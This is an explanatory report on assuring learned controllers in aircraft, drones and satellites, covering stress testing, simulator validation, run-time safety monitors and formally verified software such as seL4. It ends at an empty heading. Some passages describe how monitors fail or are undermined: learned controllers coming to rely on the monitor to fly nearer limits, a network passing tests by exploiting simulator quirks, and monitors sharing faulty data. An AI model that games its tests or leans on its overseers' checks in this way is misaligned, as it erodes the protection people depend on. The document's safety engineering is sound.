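Ordinary simulation would need half a million runs, on average, to produce one such failure. But the correction requires knowing how common the combination really is. If it occurs on one approach in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. A team that doesn't think of a dangerous combination may sample it less often than ordinary simulation would, and so underestimate the risk.

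Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for failures in a simulation. The program controls disturbances, such as the movements of another aircraft, and earns a large reward for causing a failure. If a run ends safely, the program loses points according to how far the run was from a failure, which guides it towards failures in later runs. It also loses points for each unlikely disturbance. Over many runs, it learns to find the most likely path to a failure.

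*Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, both fitted with a prototype of ACAS X. In 18 of them, the program found a near-collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to the first alert. The lower aircraft then started to climb, and the system changed its advice too late. Developers can examine these specific failures, but 18% is not the failure rate, because the search began with encounters likely to go wrong and was designed to make them worse.

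The method has also exposed faults in a flight management system, which plans an aircraft's route. In one case, a predicted curve ran about 3 nautical miles past the waypoint where it should have ended, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. This could reveal mistakes that a retrained drone makes but its previous version didn't.

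For defence, the score needs changing. It penalises unlikely disturbances, so the program avoids them, but an enemy will arrange an unlikely disturbance if it works. The penalty should instead depend on how much the disturbance would cost the enemy. A painted sheet, for example, should carry a small penalty because it is cheap, even if no drone has ever encountered one.

Finding no failures doesn't show that none exist. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) says this applies to both stress testing and estimates of failure probability, since neither necessarily covers every scenario. Nor can a developer assume that a system that handles the hardest cases will handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that eight driving autopilots lacked this consistency, so an autopilot can pass a critical test and fail a less critical one.

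Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to each output of a network, whatever the network's internal design. For the satellite, engineers could take 999 images with known distances, none of them used in training, and rank the network's errors on them from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 4 metres, the range "estimate plus or minus 4 metres" will contain the true distance for a new image with a probability of at least 99%. This holds if the new image comes from the same source as the others, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking.

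That probability is an average over all images. If 1% of images have severe glare, the network could be wrong on every one of them and still meet the 99% figure. At that rate, a ten-minute approach with one estimate per second would have about six estimates outside the margin, quite possibly in a row. Going from 99% to 99.999% requires at least 99,999 images, so this method still needs a lot of data when failures must be rare. If the appearance of the other satellite is changed by its owner, the new images no longer come from the same source.

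### When a simulated flight counts

Simulated sorties are cheap, so running a million of them looks like an easy way to satisfy the 3/*p* rule. However, they count only to the extent that the simulator gives the same result as reality. Suppose a team flies 300 real sorties without a failure, recreates the conditions of each in the simulator, and gets the same outcome every time. It can then be 95% confident that the simulator and reality disagree on fewer than 1% of sorties. A real failure requires either a simulated failure or a disagreement, so:

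*real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + probability of disagreement*

A million simulated sorties without a failure make the first part tiny, but the second could still be almost 1%. The 300 real sorties would have supported a 1% limit without any simulator. To claim a lower limit, the team needs reasons to trust the simulator beyond those 300 comparisons. For instance, it could check the thruster model against thousands of firings on a test bench. Such checks help, but the team would still have to show that the components behave together as they do separately.

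The claim being tested determines what the simulator must reproduce. For the inspection satellite, this includes the motion of both craft, the delay before each thruster fires and, above all, the network's mistakes. Images that look realistic may not produce the same mistakes as real ones. To check, engineers could photograph a model of the target under a bright lamp, generate the same scenes by computer, and compare the network's distance errors on the two sets of images. If the errors reach 6 metres on the photographs but only 4 on the generated images, the simulator can't support a claim that they stay below 5.

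People are harder to simulate. In the ACAS X search, the simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. Real pilots do not always obey. Over Überlingen in 2002, a Russian crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb, and 71 people died in the collision. An enemy is even harder to simulate, because a past battle can validate a model of how the enemy fought then, but not of the tactics it will invent after encountering the drone.

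Simulation can still prepare a system well for flight, as it did for the LeLaR satellite controller and the AI pilots tested in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Governments are now funding military simulators. On 23 November 2026, two British government funds announced an investment in Agon as part of a $70 million funding round. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*. Possible uses include defence against drones and checking that AI tools still work when an enemy disrupts their communications.

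The Cabinet Office, an investor, calls the simulations realistic and the testing rapid and affordable. The claims about speed and cost are plausible, since field trials are slow and expensive. But the announcement contains no comparison between simulated and real results, so the claim of realism is so far unsupported.

Agon also wants to use its infrastructure for both training and validation. This is efficient, but a network can learn a simulator's quirks, such as the way it draws shadows, and then pass every test in that simulator by relying on them. Testing in a separately built simulator would help, and real trials would help more. A ministry could ask Agon to predict the results of a field trial, including how often each system will fail and in what conditions. The ministry could then publish as much of the comparison between predicted and actual results as secrecy allows.

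## Limiting a learned controller with a verified safety monitor

Testing can't show that the inspection satellite's neural network almost never makes a dangerous mistake, and proof covers only part of what the camera might see. The satellite can still be safe if a simpler, verified program checks every command before it reaches the thrusters and overrides the network near a safety limit. Limiting a learned component in this way is called run-time assurance. The program only has to detect dangerous commands, which is usually much easier than finding good ones.

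### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general form of this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. For example, suppose nobody can prove that a fast new sorting program works. A short checking program can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails either check, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if the new program is faulty. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

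A vehicle can't undo a bad manoeuvre, so its monitor has to check each command in advance:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as firing a thruster for one second.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the vehicle.
3. It checks that the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If so, the command goes to the thrusters. If not, the backup controller takes over.
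5. When the vehicle is well clear of the limit, the monitor can return control to the learned controller.

Step 3 is necessary because a vehicle can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. A satellite 5 metres outside the forbidden zone and approaching it at 1 metre per second has broken no rule yet, but its thrusters may be too weak to stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle inside a smaller set of states from which a safe way out still exists.

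Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish two ways to define that set. Engineers can work out a formula for it beforehand, which is quick to evaluate in flight but hard to find without being too cautious. Or the monitor can simulate the backup controller during the mission and see whether it would succeed, which is easier to write but takes more computing. In one of their test problems, keeping a pendulum upright, the monitor simulates up to 100 steps, or five seconds. A pendulum that stays up for five simulated seconds might still fall in the sixth. The satellite's monitor could avoid this problem by ending each simulation in a state that stays safe by itself, such as an elliptical path around the other satellite that needs no fuel. (This works only if the other satellite doesn't manoeuvre.)

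The benefit of Simplex is easiest to see as a multiplication:

*P(accident) = P(unsafe command) × P(monitor or backup fails, given an unsafe command)*

Suppose the learned controller gives an unsafe command on one approach in 100, and the monitor or backup fails on one in 1,000 of those occasions. An accident then happens on one approach in 100,000. By the 3/*p* rule, checking the two figures separately takes about 300 clean approaches and 3,000 successful rescues, most of which can happen on a test bench, instead of 300,000 clean approaches. (If each figure has 95% confidence, the combination has at least 90%.)

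Tests have to measure the monitor's failure rate in the conditions that make the controller issue unsafe commands, because the same conditions can also disable the monitor. If glare confuses the controller and also disables the monitor half the time, the accident rate is one in 200.

Sha also considered building several complicated versions and comparing them. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on the 2001 paper, summarises Sha's conclusion that splitting effort between versions can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple core that secures the critical functions matters most. That core still has to run correctly on real hardware, which requires a separate proof about its code.

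### How fast the satellite may approach

The satellite must stay more than 30 metres from its target. Let *s* be the distance left before it reaches that limit, *v* its closing speed and *a* the braking its thrusters can provide. It needs a distance of *v²/(2a)* to stop, so the monitor has to enforce:

*v²/(2a) ≤ s*

If the thrusters can brake at 0.02 m/s² and 50 metres remain, *v* can be at most 1.41 m/s.

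This figure assumes instant braking and perfect knowledge of the distance. Suppose instead that two seconds pass before the thrusters respond, and that the distance estimate may be wrong by 5 metres, the limit the earlier requirement put on the neural network. The satellite coasts for 2*v* metres before it starts to brake, and may have only 45 metres left:

*2v + 25v² ≤ 45*

The limit falls to 1.30 m/s. If the learned controller might be accelerating towards the target during the two seconds, the limit is 1.26 m/s.

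The braking figure is also an assumption, and getting it wrong is more dangerous. If half the thrusters fail, a satellite travelling at 1.30 m/s needs 87 metres to stop, so it would cross the whole 30-metre zone and hit the target. Designers who want the satellite to survive this failure have to plan for braking of 0.01 m/s² from the start, which limits the speed to 0.93 m/s and makes the inspection take longer.

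Two craft in neighbouring orbits also follow curved paths relative to each other. At the orbital rate that Hamilton and colleagues use, a satellite closing at 1.3 m/s accelerates sideways at nearly 0.003 m/s², more than a tenth of its maximum braking deceleration. A real monitor would need the orbital equations, but the reasoning would be the same.

### Switching and filtering

Simplex switches between two controllers. A filter instead replaces an unsafe command from the learned controller with the nearest safe one, so that controller keeps as much influence as safety allows.

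The usual way to define "safe" for a filter is a control-barrier condition. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that measures the remaining safety margin and is never negative when the vehicle is safe. For the satellite, a good choice is the distance that would be left over after full braking:

*h = s − v²/(2a)*

The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

*dh/dt ≥ −k × h*

The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller. If *k* is 0.02 per second, a margin of 25 metres may shrink by up to 50 centimetres per second and a margin of 1 metre by up to 2 centimetres per second. A margin of zero must not shrink at all. If the vehicle starts safe and the equations describe it correctly, it stays safe.

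Suppose the satellite is 50 metres from its limit and closing at 1 m/s. It needs 25 metres to stop at full braking power, which leaves a margin *h* of 25 metres. The learned controller proposes to coast, which would shrink the margin by 1 metre per second, twice the permitted rate. The filter instead sends the thrusters the nearest safe command, which is to brake at half power, or 0.01 m/s². A switching monitor would let the satellite coast for another 25 seconds and then brake at full power.

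| | Switching | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | At the last safe moment | Earlier, as the margin shrinks |
| What it does | Hands control to the backup | Makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition |
| What engineers must verify | The monitor and the backup controller | The margin formula, the model of the vehicle and the program that finds the nearest safe command |
| Main drawback | Abrupt takeovers | Frequent interference, which depends on the choice of *k* |

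*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory project that used filtering for most of its 14 satellite safety constraints, but switching for those that engineers couldn't write as barriers, such as a limit on total fuel use. Besides avoiding collisions, a satellite must not point sensitive instruments at the Sun, overheat, drain its battery or lose contact with the ground. If it loses power, its natural drift must not carry it into the other craft.

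The filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step, which takes time on slow spacecraft processors. Hobbs and colleagues report that stopping the solver after five or six rounds gives a nearly optimal answer. This reduces the computation, but a safety case would also need to show that the early answer satisfies the constraints, since a nearly optimal command can still be slightly unsafe.

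### Ground-collision avoidance

The best flight record for this kind of monitor comes from piloted aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a fighter's predicted path with a digital terrain map and takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A human pilot replaces the learned controller, but the architecture is the same because the monitor doesn't need information about how the pilot makes decisions.

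Airman's *Point of Recovery* (2016) describes how the system saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. His F-16 fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor called on him to recover but got no response. With less than four seconds left, the system rolled the aircraft upright, pulled it into a 5-G climb and levelled it off. The instructor did not know the system had done this until he watched the cockpit recording after the mission.

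According to Air Combat Command, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights during development without a failure. By the 3/*p* rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.2% per pull-up, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. The system entered service in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch put the total at 13 or more pilots and 12 F-16s. She was announcing a sale of the system to Israel, but the increase is plausible.

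The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground, but this is a forecast. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The monitor cannot correct for engine failures or missiles.

A monitor that pulls up when there is no danger can spoil an attack, expose the aircraft or lead the pilot to switch it off. Auto GCAS reduces this risk by waiting. In its first rescue, from a steep strafing dive, it acted "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The pilot can also override it. But there seems to be no public count of unwanted activations to compare with the count of rescues, so outsiders can't judge how well waiting prevents them.

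The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data that left out the number of hours flown. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, discovered the omission when he reviewed the decision in 2003. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from people reacting too slowly or being unable to react, rather than from combat or mechanical faults. The public record of rescues also needs a figure, such as hours flown, to compare the rescues against.

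### Learned agents in the X-62A

In the X-62A, the monitored pilot is a learned agent. The aircraft is a two-seat F-16 whose programmable flight controls let it imitate other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 flights with AI agents, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, while the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time but didn't need to during the dogfights.

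In further tests in April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to steer the aircraft through 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026) reports that, at the same time, the Air Force Test Pilot School tested improved safety rules that keep an agent within user-set limits and flew an agent from an outside supplier. In another campaign, a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles at more than 100 test points, according to Army Recognition.

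These tests show the most attractive feature of run-time assurance for defence, which is that engineers can retrain the agent without losing a guarantee that depends on the monitor and backup. An air force could therefore update the agent quickly without proving everything again. The newer VENOM programme, which fits ordinary F-16s with an autonomy kit, takes a similar approach. Taylor (2026) explains in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* that the kit connects to the flight controls without changing the aircraft's core software, and that a pilot can switch between human and AI control.

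However, all these flights relied heavily on the pilot for safety. Trained people watched the agent, understood the wider situation and could take over in ways that no written rule covered, whereas the patrol drone and the inspection satellite have nobody on board. The number of intercepts is also small for a safety claim, since even 27 flawless ones would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The most useful results for a drone without a pilot would be how often the safety rules or the pilot stepped in during these flights, and what the agent was trying to do each time.

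### Does the controller come to depend on the monitor?

A learned controller that trains with a monitor may never learn to stay safe without it. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 controllers in simulation. They used two learning algorithms, four kinds of monitor and three tasks (keeping a pendulum upright, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three). They trained each configuration ten times from different random starting points and tested every controller 100 times, with the monitor on and off.

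The table gives the results for one algorithm and a switching monitor that simulates its backup. In half the cases, the controller lost points during training whenever the monitor stepped in.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
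| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some controllers became dependent on the monitor and others did not, even with identical settings, so dependence is partly due to the random starting point. A penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it, as the second docking row shows. Switching monitors that use a formula worked out in advance produced the most consistent controllers. Hamilton and colleagues suggest this is because these monitors intervene only at the last moment, which leaves the controller more room to learn from its own choices, whereas filters keep correcting it.

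The most effective arrangement overall trained the controller without a monitor and penalised it for breaking a safety limit. That is fine in simulation, where crashes do no damage. If training has to take place on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor and penalising the controller whenever the monitor intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn in their later report that controllers come to rely on the monitor in risky states unless each intervention is penalised.

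*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the monitor and its penalty, the average wait for a simulated quadrotor fell from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds, and one measure of how far it strayed from its target state tripled. The paper counts the controller's ability to use the monitor's protection as an advantage. That is reasonable if the monitor never fails, but a controller that relies on the monitor to fly closer to the limit gives more unsafe commands, which raises the first factor in the accident formula. A buyer should therefore ask for simulated results with the monitor off, even if it will always be on in service.

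The docking study also shows that a monitor can reliably enforce the wrong limit. The task counts an arrival within 20 metres of the other craft as a crash if the speed is above 0.2 m/s. The monitor's speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance, or about 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. A spacecraft could therefore stay within the monitor's limit and still crash by the task's definition, which may explain some of the failures with the monitor on.

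All this spacecraft evidence comes from simulations and laboratory work. Hobbs and colleagues built a laboratory in which small drones imitate satellites by following orbital equations. This tests the software on moving vehicles but can't reproduce sunlight in space or the wear on a thruster. They leave open whether operators understand the interface for changing, ranking or turning off safety limits. That needs study before anyone relies on the interface, because an operator who turns off the wrong limit removes its protection altogether.

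### When the monitor and controller share bad data

In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with a cooperative satellite that it was supposed to approach without help from the ground. NASA's investigators found that the spacecraft's main satellite-navigation receiver misreported its speed by about 0.6 m/s. DART's collision-avoidance software couldn't prevent the crash because it relied on the same faulty navigation data as the guidance system it was meant to back up.

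An error of that size would defeat the inspection satellite's monitor as well. Suppose the satellite is closing at 1.3 m/s but its sensors report 0.7 m/s. The monitor calculates that the satellite needs about 14 metres to react and stop, when it needs about 45. The satellite could start braking 31 metres too late, more than the length of the 30-metre safety zone. It would then hit its target even if the braking formula and the code had both been proven correct.

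The shared part can also be a computer. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked why the air force hadn't yet installed Auto GCAS. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and couldn't have acted if that computer had failed.

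The obvious remedy is to use separate sensors. The inspection satellite's monitor could use a laser rangefinder, which measures distance without a neural network and doesn't share the camera's problem with glare. A second copy of the same network would do little, because it would make the same mistakes. The network's own confidence shouldn't be used to decide whether to trust it either. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU* that a model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. They are describing their own company's product, which relies on an independent check, but the point applies to any learned component.

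Some limits can't be monitored with a simple sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers should trust AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough for conventional assurance. But they acknowledge that guards often need AI themselves to perceive the world. A self-driving car's monitor, for example, can't prevent a collision with a cyclist it hasn't recognised. They suggest using layers of different guards, ending in conventionally engineered ones, and splitting the operational domain into much narrower sets of conditions.

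On the patrol drone, a simple monitor can check the position, the height and the order, but it would need another learned component to tell a tank from a school bus. A monitor for the language-model planner has similar difficulty checking the meaning of a plan.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when it is outside the conditions it was built for, instead of passing on a plausible guess. The monitor can then treat "unknown" as a reason to back away. This is good design for the satellite, but an enemy who learns of it could make the drone leave by blinding its camera.

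### When there is no good fallback

Simplex assumes that a safe action exists. Near the ground, climbing is nearly always safe, which is one reason Auto GCAS works so well. In combat, however, a steady, wings-level climb makes the aircraft easy to shoot at. A damaged aircraft chased by a missile may have no safe option. A monitor can at best choose the least dangerous action, and it must do so using a model that doesn't reliably predict what the enemy will do.

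Not firing is a good fallback for the patrol drone's weapon, but its flight has no equally good fallback. If the radio link fails, the drone can return home through jammed airspace, circle until its battery runs out, or land where the enemy may capture the weapon and the model. Engineers can write any of these into the backup controller, but before takeoff a commander has to decide which loss matters most.

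Even a safe fallback can ruin the mission if the monitor uses it too often. Suppose the satellite is closing at 1 m/s, stops because of a false alarm and then speeds up again. This uses 2 m/s of its fuel budget, the total change in speed its fuel allows. If it carries enough for 20 m/s, ten false alarms leave it close to another craft with no fuel, so the backup controller no longer works either. A high intervention rate can also mean that the learned controller contributes little. In one *Learning When to Act* test with a fixed wait between commands, the monitor overrode the pendulum controller on 80.6% of steps.

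Some of this caution is unavoidable. In *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, Breeden and Panagou (2021) designed a filter that guarantees both safety and eventual docking for any disturbance up to a stated size. Because the filter must allow for the worst disturbance, it rules out some paths that would be safe when disturbances are small. Docking still succeeded in their simulations, but the target didn't manoeuvre. Allowing for a hostile target would mean planning for a larger worst case, which would leave fewer permitted paths. If the worst case were large enough, the satellite couldn't get close enough to inspect the target.

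Safety constraints can also conflict. For example, one constraint might require the satellite to brake at 0.01 m/s² or more to avoid the craft ahead, while another forbids any braking because a second inspector is close behind. No command satisfies both, so the filter can't find a safe action. The interface that Hobbs and colleagues designed lets operators rank the constraints, which determines which one to relax but doesn't make the result safe.

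Aircraft face the same problem when avoiding another aircraft would mean diving towards a hillside. The Air Force Research Laboratory's team therefore combined Auto GCAS with an air collision avoidance system in a single design, instead of running two monitors that might give opposite commands.

When several vehicles fly together, each one's monitor also depends on what the others do. Hobbs and colleagues describe a simulation of three inspection satellites in which a collision was practically certain when a satellite was less than 250 metres from its next waypoint and likely to cross another's path. Airliners reduce this kind of conflict by exchanging messages, so that one climbs while the other descends. Drones in a jammed area can't rely on such messages, so each monitor would have to allow for the worst move any neighbour could make, and the swarm would need much more room.

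## Verified software and reliable hardware beneath the AI

The inspection satellite's monitor can fail even if its braking formula and the neural network are both sound, because it depends on the computer it runs on. If the operating system stops the monitor at the wrong moment, or a faulty camera driver overwrites the distance reading, the satellite loses its protection.

Attackers look for such faults. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers broke into a car in 2011 with a doctored song. The song played normally on a PC, but on the car's CD player its hidden data overflowed a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory, and ran as a program. All the car's computers could exchange messages, so an attacker who controlled one could replace the software on the others, including those that controlled the brakes.

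Engineers can check this kind of software more thoroughly than a neural network, because people wrote it to do something specific. They mainly use model checking and proof of code.

### Model checking and proof of code

In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified model of the program with a finite number of states, and a tool visits every state the model can reach. If a state breaks a requirement, the tool prints the steps that led there. This works especially well for programs that run several tasks at once. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and testing may never hit the one that causes a failure. The tool doesn't have to try every order, because many of them lead to the same state. The two tasks have only 121 combinations of positions, although any data they share will multiply that number.

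Proof of code applies to the program itself. The engineer states precisely what the code should do and builds a logical argument that it does so for every input. A computer then checks the argument. The engineer does not have to leave out details to keep the number of states small, but people have traditionally had to find most of the argument themselves. Model checking takes much less work, but its result is only as reliable as the simplified model.

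### Remote Agent

In May 1999, Remote Agent, an autonomous NASA software agent with no learned components, took control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Ground staff normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and worked out the commands itself. A planner drew up a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to find faults.

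The executive ran many tasks at once, and some could conflict, for example if one task turned a camera on while another turned it off. Each task therefore locked the conditions it needed in a shared table. A background task, the watcher, looked for locked conditions that had stopped being true and had to warn every task that relied on them. In the notation used earlier for the drone's rules, the requirement was:

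*G (broken → F informed)*

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked the Remote Agent's executive in 1997, two years before the flight. They turned about 3,000 lines of its code into a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks, and then spent about one more person-week checking the model with a tool called SPIN. They found five errors. One only wasted effort, but the other four were timing errors that the developers acknowledged testing would probably have missed.

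One of the four errors was in the watcher, which checked whether anything had changed and went to sleep if nothing had. If a change arrived after the check but before the watcher fell asleep, it missed the signal to wake up. Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

On 17 May 1999 the agent took over the probe and ran smoothly for about 20 hours, but then failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. Two of the executive's tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same check-then-sleep error in a different part of the executive, which the developers had written after the 1997 check ended. Havelund and colleagues had also set out to evaluate the method rather than to clear the program for flight, and didn't have the resources to check the whole program.

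*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the deadlock had never occurred in thousands of earlier races between those tasks on the ground. By the 3/*p* rule, 3,000 races without a deadlock would rule out only a probability above one in 1,000, and only if the timing on the ground matched the timing in flight. The team still found over 800 bugs in six months on its cheaper simulators, but one of the most realistic test rigs allowed only ten tests in four weeks.

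Havelund's group then tested whether model checking could have found the fault. Over a weekend, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines without knowing where the error was, and others modelled them. The tool found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The experiment wasn't completely blind, because several people recognised the pattern from 1997. That also suggests a simple precaution: when a check finds an error, engineers should search the rest of the code, and all later code, for the same pattern.

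The agent's team quickly wrote a repair, but the mission's managers refused to send it because nobody had tested it enough. They judged that the fault was unlikely to recur and ran a new six-hour scenario with it still in place, and the agent met its remaining objectives. They could take this risk because the ground or the probe's own fault protection could disable the agent with a single command. The inspection satellite needs a similar safeguard that works without the ground, such as a simple timer circuit that starts the retreat burn if the monitor stops sending a regular signal.

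### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used mathematical proofs about code to keep attackers out of real vehicles. It first hired a red team of professional attackers and gave them six weeks with the vehicles, documentation and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over a quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. In 2013 they gained enough access to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

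Engineers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages that rule out common memory errors. Fisher and colleagues report that they proved that no attack on the quadcopter could exploit memory errors, that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message that reached it eventually affected the motors. The red team got another six weeks, again with all the source code, and failed to break in.

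Little Bird's software was too big to rewrite, so its engineers used the seL4 kernel to separate the critical software from the rest. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4 is proven to enforce integrity, which means that a program can't change data outside its permissions, whatever it does. The proof also shows that no program can gain permissions beyond those in the designers' policy. A designer can therefore put untrustworthy software in one compartment and critical software in another, with only a narrow channel for messages between them.

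The helicopter's mission computer had two such compartments, as Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, explains. One held the code for communicating with the ground station and the flight computer. The other held the camera software and an ordinary Linux system, and this is where the red team installed its code. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attack compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safety of the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. (DARPA (2025) puts two test pilots on board.)

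This is strong evidence, because the attackers knew the design and started from inside the computer. The same arrangement would suit the patrol drone, with the language-model planner in one compartment and the authorisation check in the other. An enemy who gained complete control of the planner still couldn't use it to rewrite the record of valid orders. However, the HACMS engineers left several things outside the proof or assumed them to be sound.

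| Outside the proof | What could happen to the patrol drone |
|---|---|
| Faults in the hardware | A flipped bit gives the planner access to the order record |
| Physical access | The enemy captures a drone and opens it |
| Jamming or flooding of the radio link | The message withdrawing an order never arrives |
| Weak encryption or a stolen key | A forged order passes every check |
| Timing channels | A program works out a secret from how long another program takes |

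Neural networks often run on separate accelerator chips that can write directly to memory. Such a chip could bypass the kernel's separation unless designers correctly configure other hardware to restrict where it writes.

Most of the software on the vehicles also had no proof. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the tools don't yet provide an overall proof of a system's security. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents a kind of attack that it considers a threat both to the HACMS approach and to run-time monitoring used alone.

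### What the proof cost

The first full proof of the seL4 kernel, finished in 2009, covered 8,700 lines of code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of code, and took about 20 person-years. Roughly 11 of these went into proving the kernel itself and the rest into tools that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The kernel has since grown to about 10,000 lines, and its developers have had to maintain the proof as the code changes.

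Proving a whole aircraft's software correct is too expensive. But a kernel is worth proving because many systems can use it, and Boeing's own engineers, who weren't specialists in proof, did most of the work of fitting it to Little Bird. The air team's whole project cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

DARPA's later programmes have tried to reduce the need for specialists. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering built the HACMS methods into design tools, and PROVERS aims to let ordinary software teams keep proofs up to date as they change their code. Collins Aerospace (2025), in a presentation on its RapidEdge mission software, reported that a PROVERS team had completed a first integration of seL4. RapidEdge connects an aircraft's sensors and autopilot to autonomous behaviours, which puts the kernel closer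 to AI than it was on Little Bird, but a first integration is much weaker evidence than a flight under attack.

### Checking the monitor's code

Small programs of a restricted kind take far less work to prove correct, and a safety monitor is usually such a program. Copilot, a language for writing monitors (unrelated to Microsoft's AI assistant), lets engineers describe the conditions for an alarm and then generates code in C, a language that flight computers commonly use. The generator might make a mistake, so Scott, Perez and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which proves each generated program equivalent to its description (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, 2025).

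The tool must show that the program and the description start in matching states, that each step keeps them matching, and that they raise the same alarms with the same values. If these conditions hold, the two match for as long as the monitor runs. For a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, the proof consists of 5 small claims about the start and 44 about a step. An automatic solver settles them without help from the engineer.

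While testing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several errors in Copilot, including some that could corrupt memory. Another error made the C code give the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0, so a monitor using the sign of the satellite's closing speed could have mistaken a stationary satellite for a moving one. They have also applied the tool to NASA drone monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite-navigation signal.

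The tool took just under a year to build, partly because the code it generates contains no loops, which are among the hardest things to reason about. Keeping the effort low also involved compromises. The proof relies on a standard compiler, Clang, and covers a version of the program compiled without optimisations, so engineers have to trust the optimiser if the optimised version flies. Tests and measurements provided the evidence that the NASA monitors stayed within their time and memory limits.

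Another compromise, in how the tool handles decimal arithmetic, matters more for the satellite. By default, it checks that the program performs the same calculations in the same order as the description, but does not check their results. The satellite's monitor tests whether *v²/(2a)* is at most *s*. CopilotVerifier could prove that the C code makes this comparison, but not that rounding never lets the satellite go slightly too fast. The designers would need to add a margin for rounding and check the code that responds to the alarm, since the tool assumes that this code behaves properly.

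### When AI writes the code and the proof

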